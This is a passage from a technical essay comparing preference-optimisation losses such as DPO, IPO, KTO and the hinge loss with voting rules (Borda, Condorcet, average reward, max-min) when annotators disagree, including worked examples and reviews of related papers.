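A beats each rival head-to-head, so it is the Condorcet winner, the choice of pairwise majority rule. But B has the highest Borda sum, the total of an option's vote shares, with 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for C. The table shows the ideal policies when all pairs are equally common, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. The KTO result also assumes equal weights and a baseline held at zero.

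| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19% | 81% | under 0.01% |
| IPO | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| KTO | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| SLiC hinge | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |

To check the hinge result, let a, b and c be the implicit rewards of answers A, B and C, and fix c = 0. At a = b = 1, the A–B comparisons contribute 1 to the loss, the A–C comparisons 0.8 and the B–C comparisons 0.2, for a total of 2. A small move of size t from this point has the following effects.

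| Move | Change in A–B | Change in the comparison with C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A | −0.2t | +0.4t | +0.2t |
| Lower A | +0.2t | +0.2t | +0.4t |
| Raise B | +0.2t | +0.1t | +0.3t |
| Lower B | −0.2t | +0.8t | +0.6t |

When A and B each score 1 above C, moving either one up or down raises the loss, and moving both adds the two effects. Because the hinge loss is convex, no other point has a lower loss, so A and B tie. B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, so widening the gap over C lowers the loss more for B than for A, but only until the gap reaches 1.

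The tie takes a long time to appear. At the first training step, each loss in this family pushes an answer up or down in proportion to its wins minus its losses, which are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and −1.0 for C. The hinge loss therefore also favours B at first. Answer A catches up only after B's lead over C reaches its limit, so a hinge run that stops early would look like a DPO run.

SimPO and ORPO also favour B if the answers are equally long. With γ = 0, SimPO solves the same equations as DPO, and B still ranks first at γ = 1. ORPO's imitation term is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as annotators chose it. For one-token answers, that means 40% for A, 43% for B and 17% for C, and the comparison term hardly changes these figures.

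*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists the hinge among the "Borda-like" losses, which this example contradicts. The error doesn't undermine their broader argument that the shape of a loss determines the voting rule. They also propose smooth losses meant to imitate two majority-based rules. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, and Kemeny's picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Both rules put A first in this example. But the Copeland loss weights each contest by the size of the majority, so it comes closer to Kemeny's rule when its curve saturates. An and colleagues tested the losses only on synthetic preferences.

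### KTO and contradictory preferences

KTO, by contrast, at first seems to favour the majority, because of a theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues. The theorem covers a prompt with exactly two possible outputs, where most labels favour one of them. Ideal DPO can still give the minority's answer a higher probability if the reference policy does, but a KTO update always raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the minority's, provided that λ_D = λ_U and the baseline stays fixed during the update. They conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes than DPO on contradictory feedback.

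The algebra is right. Splitting the contradictory pairs gives the majority answer p desirable labels and 1 − p undesirable ones, and gives the other answer the reverse. With equal weights, the loss becomes a constant plus

λ(2p − 1) · [σ(u_b) − σ(u_a)],

where u_a and u_b are β times each answer's log-ratio minus the baseline, for the majority and minority answers. The loss falls whenever the majority answer gains on the other one, whatever the level of the baseline.

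But the theorem compares the end of DPO training with a single step of KTO. DPO's first step also raises the majority answer's relative probability, and later steps continue to do so until the margin reaches logit(p)/β. By contrast, KTO's updates shrink but never reverse, so with unlimited training the probability of even a 51% majority's answer would approach 1. In the expenses example, where 60% of annotators favour a report to the employer, long enough KTO training would overturn the reference policy's preference for a private word, while ideal DPO at β = 0.1 would not.

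The result also depends on having only two answers. With three, KTO's data no longer show which answer was preferred to which, only how many desirable and undesirable labels each one received. In the example above, those counts favour B over A. KTO therefore follows the majority when there are two answers but the Borda count when there are three.

### How sampling can choose the winner

Because the Borda count averages over rivals, it depends on which rivals the developer samples. In the three-answer example, the difference between the counts for A and B is

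NBC(A) − NBC(B) = 0.1μ(A) + 0.1μ(B) − 0.3μ(C),

which is positive when C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled answers. At one third, DPO and IPO rank B first. A developer who filtered out some of the weak C answers before collecting labels would get A, though no annotator had changed their mind. The hinge moves as well. If A and B are equally common and C is less than half as common as either, its tie breaks in favour of A.

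Shirali and colleagues found that an even smaller change can switch which answer DPO ranks first. In their example, two equally large groups give rewards of 6 and 3 to a first answer, 1 and 9 to a second, and 4 and 4 to a third. If the first two answers are equally common, raising the third answer's sampling rate from 0.02 to 0.04 makes DPO rank the first answer above the second, although the second has the highest average reward throughout. Annotators split almost evenly between the first two answers, so a tiny advantage in comparisons with the third decides their order. More data wouldn't prevent the switch, which happens even with unlimited labels.

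To test whether real opinions are so finely balanced, the paper used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group liked each option. Changing the sampling rates could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the sensitive questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures are estimates from a model of choice, since Pew's respondents picked one option rather than comparing pairs, but they suggest that the problem is neither universal nor rare.

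Chen and colleagues prove the general version for IPO. For any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to put the Condorcet winner first. Conversely, for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO put that winner first. Sampling the winner nearly all the time works, because every other answer then loses most of its comparisons. But the developer has to know roughly which answer will win before collecting the votes.

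They also give a condition that guarantees IPO keeps the majority's order under any sampling. Whenever the majority prefers A to B and B to C, A must beat C by at least as large a margin as A beats B and as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences always meet this condition. The three-answer example fails it because A beats C by a smaller margin than B does.

The effects can build up when a developer trains in rounds, using the latest model both to write new answers and as the next reference policy. Chen and colleagues show that if majorities prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the policy can cycle among the answers indefinitely. If the majority preferences form a clear order, the policy can put almost all its probability on the top answer. They also found both patterns for DPO. Anchoring to a fixed reference policy and mixing in answers from a fixed source both reduce the cycling, but when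 the order is clear they only limit how concentrated the policy becomes.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Unlike the Borda count, the average reward takes the strength of people's preferences into account, but anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to calculate it. In the three-answer example, Siththaranjan and colleagues let A be worth 10 to its supporters and nothing to anyone else, B worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, so A is best. If A were worth only 4 to its supporters, its average would fall to 2.4 and B would be best. A's supporters would still prefer it, so every vote would stay the same, and no algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the votes alone.

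If all annotators shared one reward function, noise in their choices would show how strong their preference was, and a 60% vote would mean a mild one. With several groups, the same 60% can come from a population that leans slightly one way or from two camps that are each certain of opposite choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with such groups, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned under any continuous model of noisy choice.

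Recording who gave each label changes this. With pairs of labels from the same person, a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and add an approximate correction to DPO. If every group labels every pair of answers, an exact method exists for Bradley–Terry annotators. Let Δ_u be group u's reward gap between two answers. The probability that all groups choose the first answer is the product of the σ(Δ_u), and the probability that all choose the second is the product of the σ(−Δ_u). Since σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = e^Δ, the first probability divided by the second is e raised to the sum of the gaps. The developer can therefore estimate this ratio from the unanimous votes alone, then take its logarithm and divide by the number of groups to get the average gap.

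Suppose three groups have gaps of 3, −1 and −1. Two groups lean towards the second answer, but the gaps sum to 1, so unanimous votes favour the first answer by 2.7 to 1. However, the groups agree on only about 9% of such comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the right answer must discard every split vote.

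They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF prompts and three artificial groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement between the model's implicit reward and the true average rose from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7%. With an explicit reward model, it rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Using an explicit reward model made a far larger difference here than correcting for disagreement. As an alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores and relabelling the data. The data would then reflect the choice of rule, so a developer could use any offline loss.

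Max-min objectives use group identities differently, to choose the policy that does best for the worst-off group. This requires comparing levels of reward between groups, which preference labels don't determine. Suppose group 1 gives rewards of 3 and 1 to answers X and Y, and group 2 gives 0 and 1.5. The worst-off group gets 0 from X and 1 from Y, so max-min picks Y. Adding 5 to both of group 2's rewards changes none of its choices, but the worst-off group now gets 3 from X and 1 from Y, so max-min picks X. X has the higher average reward in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, avoid this ambiguity. A developer can still use max-min by setting a common zero, such as each group's average reward under the reference policy, but choosing that zero is an ethical decision about what counts as being badly off.

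### Arguments for and against each rule

The best argument for the Borda count is that it favors broadly acceptable answers. In the three-answer example, nobody ranks B last, but 40% of annotators rank A last. A company whose assistant serves everyone might well prefer B. The argument is weaker if the company chose the competing answers carelessly, because B's count depends on how often it was compared with C. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda voting rewards dishonesty. If slightly more than a sixth of A's supporters falsely marked C above B, B's sum would drop below 1.2 and A would win.

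Majority rule doesn't depend on how often each rival appears, as long as the developer collects enough votes on each pair. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that the Condorcet winner, the answer a majority prefers to each alternative, best represents the population and that a model should return it. When majorities form a cycle and no such winner exists, the paper recommends a lottery over answers, which a language model can carry out by sampling. The weakness of majority rule is that it ignores how strongly people feel. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. Majority rule picks that answer, and so does the Borda count, which agrees with the majority whenever there are only two answers.

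Average reward would protect that 10%. It would also help in a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, where a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off. But they warn that giving weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. Strength of preference is also hard to measure, because under Bradley–Terry the only sign of a strong preference is consistent choice. An annotator who always applies a trivial rule therefore counts as caring more than one who hesitates over a serious question.

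Max-min protects minorities most firmly, but it lets one small group decide whenever that group's reward is lowest. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO instead favours the majority and so conflicts with theories of fairness such as John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst-off.

None of the six losses implements average reward or max-min on anonymous data. A developer who is concerned about a minority with strong views will not address that concern by switching from DPO to IPO, KTO or the hinge loss.

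### Tests on real disagreement

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024), originally titled *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, gives evidence that DPO can learn many values at once, but not about how it resolves conflicts between them. Im and Li trained models on statements expressing different traits and views, such as aversion to risk. They prove that DPO can classify new statements correctly after a limited number of training steps, under conditions that depend on how many such concepts the data contain. More examples of each concept speed up learning. But each statement has one correct label, so the values never conflict on the same prompt. In their equations, opposite labels on the same prompt push its margin in opposite directions. The paper doesn't compare DPO with other losses.

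Siththaranjan and colleagues come closer to a real conflict, using an explicit reward model. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the pooled data don't record which instruction applied. On jailbreak prompts, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the unsafe answer higher 3.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for one trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. Compared with the ordinary pooled model, this lowered the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% and accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. Predicting a range doesn't require annotators' identities, but it does require assumptions about how opinions vary, since anonymous labels aren't enough to determine that either.

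Holliday and colleagues use human disagreements from OpenAI's CoVal dataset and reference probabilities from Qwen and Mistral models. They calculate what DPO and a game-theoretic method called Nash learning from human feedback would produce, without training the models. In 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences, the votes were mixed enough for DPO to have a finite optimum, so the unbounded margins that unanimous labels cause should be uncommon when enough people judge each answer.

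Chen and colleagues' experiments are also calculations. They built preferences over four answers from the HelpSteer dataset by comparing each pair's scores on a randomly chosen quality. The conflicts are therefore between qualities such as accuracy and brevity, not between people. After filtering, 4,924 cases had a clear order of the kind that makes IPO's ranking independent of sampling, and 118 contained cycles. The filtering removed cases in between, including any like the three-answer example, so these counts don't measure how often Borda and majority rule would disagree.

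No published experiment appears to have trained models with DPO, IPO, the hinge loss and KTO on the same pairs from annotators known to disagree. Such a test would need several answers per prompt, known sampling rates and enough votes to identify the prompts where the Borda winner and the majority winner differ. On those prompts, the theory predicts that fully trained DPO and IPO models will raise the probability of the same answer most, while a model trained with the hinge loss may not. If training stops as early as it usually does, this difference could be too small to detect.
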